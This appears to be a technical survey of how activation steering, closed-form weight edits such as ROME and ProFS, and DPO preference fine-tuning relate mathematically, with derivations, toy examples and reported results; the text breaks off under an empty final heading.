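# Formal correspondences between weight editing, activation steering and preference fine-tuning

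## The three methods and what it means for two of them to be equivalent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then change its behaviour so that, for example, it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or stops producing insults. They usually do this with preference fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers. Researchers also use two methods that need less computation. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. A closed-form edit changes the weights once, using a formula instead of training.

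Weight editing, activation steering and preference fine-tuning look quite different in practice, but according to theoretical work, mostly from 2024 to 2026, they are the same operation or close approximations of one another under certain conditions. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "the same" means, and "equivalent" is used in the literature for claims of very different strength.

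### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token position a transformer keeps a running vector h, typically of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block has two layers, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each layer computes a vector from h and adds it to h:

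h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the original token's vector plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns h into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that because the unembedding is linear, every layer contributes its own separate term to the final scores. A vector that a researcher adds by hand also contributes its own term, in addition to any effect it has on later layers.

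Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce a query vector and a key vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, after scaling and a softmax, gives the weight that the first position places on the second. The value matrix W_V produces a value vector at each position, the head averages these vectors using the weights, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

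The MLP works on each position separately. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all use a gated form of it, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write as

MLP(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here W_g and W_u each map h to a longer vector, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and W_d maps the product back to the length of h. Both factors depend on h, so the effect of adding a fixed vector to h depends on the value of h before the addition.

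These formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales h before each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, repeats the usual justification that, for a fixed input, the normalization is close to a linear map plus a constant, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. This is reasonable for describing a model without an intervention, but an intervention changes the input to the normalization and therefore the scale factor.

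### Three ways to change a model

Steering adds a vector at a chosen layer of a frozen model:

h → h + mv

The number m is the multiplier, and v is the steering vector. The usual v is a difference of means. The researcher collects prompts with two answers each, one that shows some trait and one that does not, runs the model on both, and records h:

v = (mean of h on answers with the trait) − (mean of h on answers without it)

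In the multiple-choice version that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes, each answer is the letter A or B in brackets, and h comes from the position of that letter. A positive multiplier pushes the model toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away. Other versions, described in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), average h over all the tokens of a written response. The differences for individual pairs can vary widely around their mean. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 data sets and found that where steering worked worst, these differences pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to v.

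A closed-form edit replaces a weight matrix:

W → W + ΔW

with ΔW coming from a formula applied to recorded activations. In a projection edit the new matrix is (I − P)W, where P projects onto a subspace that the researcher has identified with the unwanted trait. The output of the edited matrix then has no component in that subspace, and ΔW is simply −PW. ProFS, which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, use against toxic language, is an edit of this type.

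Fine-tuning also changes W to W + ΔW, but it finds ΔW by gradient descent, taking many small steps that reduce a loss. The total change across all the weights is called the task vector. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to train fewer parameters. It restricts ΔW to a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, for a small r. For a square matrix of width 4,096, an unrestricted ΔW has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA with r = 16 trains about 131,000 numbers, and a steering vector at the same place has 4,096.

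A natural way to compare the three methods is by the activation shift Δh, the difference that an intervention makes to the hidden state at a given layer and token. Steering produces Δh = mv where it acts, which is the same vector for every input. A weight change produces Δh = ΔW h at the output of the matrix, which varies with the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with a single affine formula. Even a constant shift stays constant only at its own layer, because the nonlinear layers above it respond differently to different inputs. The intervention site (the MLP input, the MLP output, or the output of the whole block) therefore matters.

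Where a method changes the model and how it finds that change are separate choices. *YaPO* (2026) cites an earlier method, BiPO, that learns a steering vector by gradient descent on a preference loss much like the one in the next few paragraphs. An experiment that compares a difference-of-means steering vector with preference fine-tuning varies both choices, so either could explain a difference in the results.

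### The preference loss and what β does

The preference fine-tuning in this literature is mostly Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model r(x, y) to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model π to maximize

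E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt and y an answer that π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it, and β is the price per unit of movement. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

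The derivation of DPO starts from the fact that this problem has a known solution for any reward. Up to a term that does not depend on π, the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π_r), where

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best model is π_r itself. The normalizer Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can solve for the reward:

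r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The standard model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ the logistic function. Only the difference in reward counts, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What is left contains no reward model. Fitting it to the preference data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

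L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The KL penalty is no longer a separate term; it works implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The loss falls only when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model, so a preference the reference model already had does not lower the loss. The formula for π_r implies that a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(1/β), so a smaller β permits larger departures from the reference model. The factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and about 7 at β = 0.5, the value used for summarization.

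Each preference pair's gradient pushes up the log-probability of y_w and pushes down that of y_l, with a weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half. The first step is therefore a plain average over the data, which makes it much easier to analyse than the rest of training. The weighting matters later in training, because Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without it can make the model degenerate, and their samples include answers that repeat "when" dozens of times.

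### Five claims under one word

"Equivalent" can mean at least five things when someone applies it to two interventions.

1. Same output on every input. The two altered models assign the same probabilities whatever the text.
2. Agreement to first order. The two effects differ only by terms that shrink with the square of the size of the change, so that halving the change cuts the discrepancy to about a quarter.
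3. Same activation shift on a given data set. At some layer, Δh is the same vector for each token in those data.
4. Same behaviour on the training task. Both interventions reduce toxic output by the same amount, for instance, on prompts like those that served to build them.
5. Same behaviour on new tasks.

Identical output on every input is the strongest of these for behaviour, since it guarantees that the models behave the same on any task. It doesn't guarantee anything about their internals, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that two models can match on every input while running radically different computations.

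A toy case shows how easily the weaker claims can hold when the stronger ones fail. Suppose h has two coordinates at the site, and the model refuses a request whenever the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. In all the training prompts the first coordinate is 1 and the second lies between −0.3 and 0.3. One developer adds the steering vector (0, 1). Another edits the weights so that the layer adds the first coordinate to the second. On every training prompt both interventions produce the shift (0, 1), and both models now refuse. On a new prompt where h is (−1, 0), steering gives (−1, 1) and the model refuses, while the weight edit gives (−1, −1) and the model complies. Comparing activations or behaviour on the training prompts could not have revealed this difference.

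Identical behavior also doesn't imply identical activation shifts. If refusal depends only on the second coordinate, a developer who adds (3, 1) instead of (0, 1) gets the same refusals on every prompt but shifts the activations differently.

Two methods that agree to first order can still differ when the change is large. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, z) and z = 1, lowering either its input or its output by 0.1 gives 0.9. But lowering the input by 3 gives 0, while lowering the output by 3 gives −2. A proof of first-order agreement therefore doesn't establish that two methods agree at the multipliers used in practice unless someone also shows that those multipliers are small enough.

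Anyone who wants to swap one method for another needs both to produce the same behaviour on new tasks. None of the weaker claims of equivalence implies this without a further assumption about how new inputs resemble old ones.

### What is at stake

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of the methods' practical merits. It rates ways of adapting a model on eight criteria, using published evidence. Its category "difference-based steering" covers the difference of means and closely related methods.

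| Criterion | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Difference-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on similar data | good | good | good |
| Generalization to new settings | good | good | mixed |
| Specificity (few side effects) | poor | mixed | good |
| Compute efficiency | poor | good | good |
| Data efficiency | poor | mixed | good |
| Composability with other changes | poor | good | mixed |
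| Usability | poor | poor | mixed |
| Reversibility | poor | good | good |

The evidence behind the ratings for steering includes vectors built from as few as two pairs of prompts, although a stable vector seems to take about 80 to 100 pairs, after which more data add little. Steering has modest side effects, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2 to 4%. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and at least one looks too harsh, because fine-tuning is hard to reverse only for someone who has thrown away the original weights. Steering's real advantage is that an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next. The comparison omits closed-form edits, which would presumably need few resources, like steering, but persist like fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues' edit used 500 preference pairs, compared with 2,000 for DPO, and reduced toxicity by a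 comparable or greater amount.

Generalization is the only criterion on which difference-based steering rates below full fine-tuning. On this evidence, the main reason to fine-tune is how the model behaves in new settings, where equivalence is also hardest to establish. Ostermann and colleagues advise changing the weights when a change should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be local or temporary. If the methods generalized in the same way, that choice would be a matter of convenience, and developers could skip the training run for many purposes. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) already pursues this idea by deriving a steering vector from the kind of preference data that DPO trains on.

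An equivalence could also explain fine-tuning without replacing it. Fine-tuning changes millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading them. If their combined effect were nearly the same as adding one known vector, researchers could inspect that vector or subtract it. Anyone else with access to the weights could subtract it too, which is a risk when the vector is what makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

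Researchers describe the relation between these methods in four ways. Xu and colleagues hold that steering, LoRA and fine-tuning are all one kind of weight change, since each adds something to a layer's weight matrix or to its constant term. Uppaal and colleagues argue that a closed-form edit can substitute for preference training because it resembles a "denoised version of a single DPO step". Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) go further in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO itself amounts to a steering vector, a shift in nearly the same direction for every prompt. Adila and colleagues find that steering matches fine-tuning only to first order, and that the match depends on the intervention site. They also use "steering" more broadly than the other three groups, to include trained functions of h as well as fixed vectors.

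## The view that all three are one kind of weight change

A transformer does most of its arithmetic in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and may add a constant vector b, called the bias. A fixed change to such a layer can alter W, or b, or both, and there is nothing else to alter. Xu and colleagues build their account on this fact. They write the altered layer as

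(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ are multipliers. Subtracting the original output, Wh + b, leaves the activation shift at the layer's output:

Δh = m₁ΔW h + m₂Δb

A steering vector changes only b, and LoRA in its usual form changes only W. Fine-tuning the weights of one layer, which Xu and colleagues call local weight fine-tuning, changes both. Full fine-tuning does this to every layer. The table gives their three cases and a fourth row that follows from the definition of a projection edit. The layer's input has d_in entries and its output has d_out.

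| Method | Altered layer | Activation shift | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb) | m(ΔWh + Δb) | d_in × d_out + d_out |
| LoRA of rank r | (W + mBA)h + b | mBAh | r × (d_in + d_out) |
| Steering vector | Wh + (b + mv) | mv | d_out |
| Projection edit | (I − P)Wh + b | −PWh | none |

Researchers usually add steering vectors to the residual stream, which is not the output of a linear layer. The formula still applies in many models, because the output of the MLP's last matrix, W_d, is added directly to the residual stream. Adding v to the stream after a block is the same as giving W_d a bias of v. Adding v to the input of a linear layer is also equivalent to adding a bias, in this case Wv, since W(h + v) = Wh + Wv.

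The identity fails when a nonlinear operation sits between the two places. Gemma 2, for instance, normalizes the output of W_d before adding it to the residual stream, so a constant bias on W_d produces a shift that varies with the input. In their experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues trained weight changes on W_d but added vectors to the residual stream. In Gemma, these aren't quite changes to the same linear layer.

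### Rank-one updates and projection edits

The formula shows that the methods change different terms, but it doesn't show when they have the same effect. The simplest case to work out is LoRA with r = 1. The product BA is then a column v times a row aᵀ. For any input x,

(W + vaᵀ)x = Wx + v(aᵀx)

The dot product aᵀx is a single number, so a rank-one update always adds the same direction, v, with a strength that depends on the input. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering vectors into weight edits, describes such an update by its direction, the inputs that activate it, and its strength. Adila and colleagues similarly describe an activation update as a rank-one LoRA update restricted to a single direction. However, the activation update and the rank-one update produce exactly the same output only where aᵀx = 1.

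A projection edit that removes a single direction also has rank one. If v has length 1, then P = vvᵀ, and the edited layer computes

(I − vvᵀ)Wx = Wx − v(vᵀWx)

The number vᵀWx is the amount of v in the original output. The edit subtracts that amount, so it behaves like negative steering with a multiplier that depends on the input. Removing several orthogonal directions adds one such term per direction.

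Adding a projection edit to the earlier two-dimensional example makes the differences visible. Let W be the identity matrix, v = (0, 1) and a = (1, 0). As before, steering adds 1 to the second coordinate and the weight edit, here the rank-one update, adds the first coordinate to the second. The projection edit sets the second coordinate to zero. The activation shifts are:

| Input x | Steering with v | Rank-one update vaᵀ | Projection edit |
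|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The rank-one update matches steering on (1, 0) and (1, 1), where aᵀx = 1. It is three times as strong as steering on (3, 0) and has no effect on (0, 1). The projection edit matches steering with −v on (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the second coordinate is 1, and has no effect on (1, 0) and (3, 0).

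The condition aᵀx = 1 is easy to satisfy on a small data set. Each input gives one linear equation for the entries of a, so a solution exists whenever the inputs are linearly independent. At a layer whose input has 4,096 entries, a rank-one update can therefore reproduce a steering vector exactly on as many as 4,096 linearly independent activations, but it may not do so on any others. It can reproduce the vector on every input only if some fixed linear combination of the input's coordinates always equals 1, which is equivalent to the layer having a bias term.

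### The smallest edit that produces a chosen output

So far the row a has been arbitrary. Suppose instead that a developer wants the layer to send one particular input k to a chosen output v*, while changing the weights as little as possible. The requirement is

ΔW k = v* − Wk

Many matrices satisfy this. To find the smallest, measure the size of ΔW by the sum of its squared entries and minimize half that sum subject to the requirement, using a vector of Lagrange multipliers λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW = λkᵀ, so the best solution has rank one even though nobody asked for that. Putting it back into the requirement gives λ = (v* − Wk)/kᵀk, and therefore

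ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / kᵀk

This is a rank-one update whose column is the steering vector that would change the output at k to v*, and whose row is kᵀ/kᵀk. It shifts the output for any other input x by the same vector multiplied by kᵀx/kᵀk, which is zero when x is orthogonal to k. With W = I, k = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 1), the formula gives the rank-one update in the table above.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an older method for changing facts in language models, is a variant of this formula. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The method treats the MLP's last matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the input to that matrix at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over texts that begin with different random words.

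ROME minimizes the disturbance to what the matrix already stores, instead of the size of the edit. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and those of V their values. If W is already the least-squares fit to these, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ must fit them as well as it can while also sending k to v*. The constraint adds one term:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + λkᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ. Subtracting the two equations gives (Ŵ − W)C = λkᵀ, and solving for λ as before gives

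ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

Up to scale, C is the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. If C is the identity, the formula reduces to the smallest edit.

The covariance can greatly change how an edit affects other inputs. Suppose that ordinary inputs are ten times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and let k = (1, 1). The smallest edit gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) half of the full shift each. ROME gives 1% to (1, 0) and 99% to (0, 1), so it has little effect along the direction in which ordinary inputs are largest.

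All of this assumes a known v*, and finding v* is the part of ROME that involves training. Meng and colleagues replace the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a free vector z, then adjust z until the model gives the new answer. An extra penalty keeps the model's predictions for prompts such as "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals. No weights change at this stage. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer architecture, states that gradient descent finds v*.

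ROME thus trains an activation intervention, then uses a formula to store the result in the weights. To get the same answer by steering, an operator would have to add the difference v* − Wk at that token. On GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the desired answer for 99.8% of 10,000 facts, compared with 99.6% for gradient training of a single layer. This accuracy is evidence that a formula can store a good vector, but not that a good vector can be found without training.

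### A prompt as a weight change

The same formula also describes in-context learning, in which a language model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any editing. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) asked what change to the weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

Consider a single token. Let f be the vector that enters the MLP when the model processes this token without the prompt, and g the vector that enters with the prompt present. The two differ because attention brings in information from the prompt. Let W be the MLP's first matrix. To make the computation without the prompt match the one with it, one needs

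(W + ΔW)f = Wg

This is the problem of the previous section with k = f and v* = Wg. The smallest solution is therefore

ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / fᵀf

Everything after W now receives the same numbers as it would with the prompt, so the MLP's output is identical. That would be the end of the matter if the MLP were the only route through the block. But the residual stream also carries the attention layer's output around the MLP, through what is known as a skip connection, and along that route the token still has f where it should have g. Adding the vector g − f at the end of the block corrects this. (With layer normalization, the weight change uses the normalized versions of f and g, and the vector uses the unnormalized ones.)

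A prompt's effect on one token in one block is therefore exactly a rank-one weight change plus a vector. With W = I, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the weight change is again the rank-one update from the earlier table, and the vector is (0, 1).

The result extends to a whole model one block at a time. Once the first block's output is right, the second block receives the right input, so the same construction applies there. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained to do linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

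Two extensions in late 2025 brought the theorem closer to the models people use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, proved it for every token position and every block, with normalization before the MLP. They also corrected the treatment of skip connections in an earlier version of the theorem, which had left the token's own residual stream out of the MLP's input. The definition of f and g above follows their more general form.

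Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, dealt with a different obstacle. Dherin and colleagues put the vector g − f into the MLP's final bias, but Llama and Gemma have no such bias. In Llama, another rank-one change, this time to W_d, can produce the missing vector:

ΔW_d = (g − f)yᵀ / yᵀy

where y is the input to W_d. The matrices W_g and W_u each receive a rank-one change as well. Gemma normalizes the output of W_d and multiplies it by a trained scale vector, so there Goldwaser and colleagues change the scale vector instead.

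They tested this on Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At each token they computed new weights and ran the model without the prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model with new weights chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, agreement fell to 87.5% because the method divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version restored agreement to 100%.

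Goldwaser and colleagues prove that the theorem's exact match is impossible if a block normalizes the MLP's output without a trained scale, because the normalized output then has a fixed length and cannot equal an arbitrary vector. They know of no real model built this way.

### From changes for one token to reusable ones

These weight changes can't simply replace the prompt, because the change is different for each token. Its row depends on f, which varies from token to token, and its column depends on g − f, which varies with how strongly the token attends to each part of the prompt.

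Suppose W = I and the prompt adds (0, 1) to two tokens, one with f = (1, 0) and the other with f = (3, 0). The smallest weight change has a lower-left entry of 1 for the first token and 1/3 for the second. No single matrix produces the right shift for both. A constant vector would work here, but only because the prompt shifts both tokens equally in this example.

The problem remains even with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Dherin and colleagues worked out this case. The prompt's contribution to attention reduces to one matrix that is the same for every token, but the change to W still differs by token because of f.

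One therefore has to recompute the weights at every step of generation. Calculating g also requires running the model with the prompt, so the procedure saves no computation. Goldwaser and colleagues accept this and call their framework a "descriptive lens".

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for a single change that works reasonably well for all tokens. They run the model with and without the prompt on a set of examples and record fᵢ and gᵢ at each token i. The constant vector with the smallest total squared error is the mean,

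δ̄ = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − fᵢ)

which is a difference of means between activations with the prompt and without it. Mazzawi and colleagues present this as a justification for the usual way of computing steering vectors. It does show that the mean is the best constant by this measure. Whether any constant is good enough is another matter, and depends on how much the individual differences vary.

For the matrix, they choose M to minimize

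Σ ‖Mfᵢ − W(gᵢ − fᵢ)‖²

The solution, when the inverse exists, is

M = [Σ W(gᵢ − fᵢ)fᵢᵀ] [Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ]⁻¹

This is a sum of rank-one terms, adjusted by an inverse covariance much as in ROME. For the two tokens in the example, the best value for the lower left entry is 0.4, which shifts them by 0.4 and 1.2, when both shifts should be 1.

In practice, Mazzawi and colleagues work through the layers one at a time, apply both the vector and the matrix, and penalize large matrices to limit overfitting. They tested the result on Gemma 3 1B:

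| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with changed weights and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Recalling 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The arithmetic tasks needed only ten examples. When rewriting toxic comments, the changed model produced toxic text about as often as the prompted model (6.2% versus 6.7% of the time), but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference answers.

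A lack of storage probably doesn't explain the poor result on capitals, since the model already knows many of them and the weights only had to encode the instruction. Accuracy on the invented dictionary also fell considerably when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the weight change. A fixed weight change can thus reproduce most of a prompt's effect on inputs like those used to compute it and still fail when the inputs are reworded. Because the method applies a matrix and a vector together, these results don't show how well a steering vector would work alone.

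### One gradient step on a vector and on a matrix

The identities so far concern changes computed by formula. The next question is what happens when a vector and a matrix at the same place are instead trained on the same data by gradient descent.

Take a linear layer with output Wxₜ + b at training token t. Let δₜ be the error signal, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient is Σδₜ for the bias and Σδₜxₜᵀ for the matrix. One step of size η gives

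Δb = −η Σ δₜ

ΔW = −η Σ δₜxₜᵀ

A change in b shifts every input by Δb. The change in W shifts a new input x by

ΔWx = −η Σ δₜ(xₜᵀx)

The two sums contain the same error signals. The vector weights them all equally, while the matrix weights each one by the similarity xₜᵀx between the training input xₜ and the new input x. If all the similarities equal 1, the shifts are identical. If they all equal some other positive number, the shifts have the same direction but different lengths.

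For example, take two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with error signals (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and let η = 1. The vector update produces a shift of (1, 1) for every input. The matrix update produces the same shift for the input (1, 1), but for (2, 2) it produces (2, 2), which is twice as long. For (1, 0) it produces only (0, 1), because that input is orthogonal to the second training input. For (−1, −1) it produces (−1, −1), which is opposite to the vector's shift.

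If the inputs consist mostly of a large shared component with small variations, the similarities will be nearly equal, and one step of matrix training will do almost the same thing as one step of vector training. If the inputs fall into groups at right angles to each other, say computer code and casual conversation, the matrix can learn a different shift for each group, while the vector has to average them.

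Assuming equal similarities is also much more realistic than assuming similarities of 1. Many models normalize a layer's input, before a trained rescaling, so that its squared length is about equal to its number of entries. For inputs with 4,096 entries, the similarity between two vectors pointing the same way is then about 4,096. At the same step size η, the matrix would produce a shift thousands of times as large as the vector's, so a fair comparison has to tune η separately for each.

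LoRA's first step fits the same pattern. Training normally starts with a random A and with B = 0, so the first step changes only B. The resulting shift is

BAx = −η Σ δₜ(Axₜ)ᵀ(Ax)

so LoRA also weights the error signals by similarity, but measures the similarity after A has compressed both inputs to r numbers.

These formulas hold exactly only for one step of plain gradient descent. After that, the two models differ, and so do their error signals. Most developers also use optimizers that rescale the gradient entry by entry, such as AdamW, which Xu and colleagues used. With these optimizers, the simple weighting by similarity no longer holds.

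### Whether a shared formula predicts anything

One objection to Xu and colleagues' account is that their formula could not have turned out to be false, because any fixed change to a linear layer is a change to W or b, whether it makes the model more polite or destroys it. Two methods can be written in the same notation and still behave differently. In the two-dimensional example, all three interventions fit the formula but give different outputs for most inputs.

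The same problem has come up in research on in-context learning. Dherin and colleagues show that, as a prompt grows token by token, the corresponding weight changes form a sequence of gradient descent steps. But they concede that one can write any sequence of weight changes this way by choosing a suitable loss, and that their result holds even for a network with random weights. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examined earlier evidence that prompts work like gradient descent and found that untrained transformers did as well as trained ones on the proposed measures. Because untrained networks give the same results, these results are little evidence of what a trained network has learned.

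Goldwaser and colleagues argue that their weight changes are "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because they too are gradient steps on a loss. That isn't much of a defence, given the concession by Dherin and colleagues. An experiment by Dherin and colleagues offers a better one. They compared the weight changes implied by a prompt with those from fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate and pointed in closely aligned directions in weight space. The results could have been different, although the experiment only tested linear regression.

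Xu and colleagues don't raise the objection, but their experiments suggest a reply. They scaled local fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors up and down, and found that the model's preference for the target trait followed a similar curve under all three methods, as did the coherence of its text. A common equation fitted the curves closely in most settings.

The similarity between the curves is a real empirical regularity, but it is weaker evidence for this view than it might seem. For a fixed input h, the shift m(ΔWh + Δb) is a constant vector multiplied by m. For one token at one layer, every weight change therefore has the same effect as adding a steering vector, and increasing m moves the activation along a straight line in all three cases. Similar curves are not very surprising as a result. The methods differ in whether that line points the same way for different inputs, which the curves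 don't measure.

Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures also suggest that the formula sorts methods by something that isn't very important. At least on their test of psychopathic tendencies, how the researchers found the change mattered far more than whether they made it to W or to b. The unmodified Gemma model scored 50%. A difference-of-means vector raised this only to 53%, while a vector trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 97%, and LoRA and local fine-tuning with the same training objective both reached 100%. The two vectors scored 44 points apart despite having the same form in the table at the start of this section, whereas LoRA, which has a different form, scored only 3 points above the trained vector. On Qwen the scores were 55% for the difference of means, 97% for the trained vector and 99% for LoRA.

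## The view that a closed-form edit stands in for preference training

Xu and colleagues found that a steering vector computed by a formula did far worse than a trained one. Uppaal and colleagues report the opposite for a weight edit. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), uses no gradient training, yet it reduced toxic language more than DPO did with four times as much data. They explain this by arguing that ProFS does what a single step of DPO would do on data without noise. The experimental result holds up fairly well for toxicity, but the explanation has gaps, some of which can be repaired.

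### How ProFS finds and removes a subspace

ProFS starts from N pairs of sentences, each pairing a toxic sentence with a non-toxic one. In the main experiments, the non-toxic sentences come from a Wikipedia data set, and a text generator wrote a toxic counterpart for each. The method then takes four steps for each layer it edits.

1. Record one vector per sentence, x⁺ for the toxic one and x⁻ for the other, and stack the N differences x⁺ − x⁻ as the rows of a matrix T₀.
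2. Compute μ, the mean of the non-toxic vectors, and remove its direction from every row: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/μᵀμ).
3. Apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to T and keep the top k directions, v₁ to v_k.
4. Form P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ and replace the MLP's last matrix, W_d, with (I − P)W_d.

The SVD first finds v₁, the direction along which the rows of T have the greatest total squared length. It then finds v₂, which has the greatest total among directions at right angles to v₁, and so on. Uppaal and colleagues chose k = 2 for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, and k = 10 for models about twenty times larger.

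Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it favours. In layer 14 of GPT-2, μ favours commas, "the" and "and", while v₁ and v₂ favour swear words and insults. The next two directions favour topic words, such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion" for v₃ and "nation" and "globalization" for v₄. With k = 2, the edit includes v₁ and v₂ but not these topic directions.

The effect of the edit depends heavily on the choice of layers. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 cut toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%.

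### A statistical model of the differences

Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. They assume that the two vectors in a pair have the form

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + B̃f̃ + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + B̃f̃ + u⁻

The μ terms represent common words, with strengths a⁺ and a⁻. The columns of B span the toxic subspace, and f gives the amount of each column in the toxic sentence. B̃f̃ is the context, which both sentences share, and the u terms are noise. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ cancels the context, and removing the direction of μ cancels the common words. What remains is

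(I − μμᵀ/μᵀμ)(x⁺ − x⁻) = B*f + g

where B* is B without its component along μ, and g is the remaining noise. Stacking all the pairs gives T = FB*ᵀ + G, in which the rows of F are the vectors f and the rows of G are the vectors g.

Without noise, the top k directions of T span the toxic subspace exactly. With noise, a standard theorem bounds the error:

‖P − P*‖ ≤ C_k ‖G‖ / σ_k(FB*ᵀ)

P* is the projection onto the true (centred) subspace, C_k is a constant, and ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector. The denominator σ_k is the k-th largest singular value of the noise-free part, so a weak toxic direction is hard to recover.

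For k = 1 and independent noise, the bound shrinks like 1/√N + 1/√D, where D is the number of entries in each vector, provided the toxic signal stays equally strong per sentence and per entry. GPT-2 medium has D = 1,024, so the bound, leaving out the constant, is 0.48 for N = 5 pairs, 0.17 for 50 and 0.08 for 500. Measured toxicity levels off similarly. It is 40.7%, 30.6% and 26.8% for the same numbers of pairs, and 26.6% for 1,000.

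The model is only approximate. Many of the pairs share little beyond their opening words, so the context doesn't fully cancel. This is presumably why topics show up in v₃ and v₄. With k = 10, the edit may well remove some useful topic information along with the insults.

### What the first step of DPO contains

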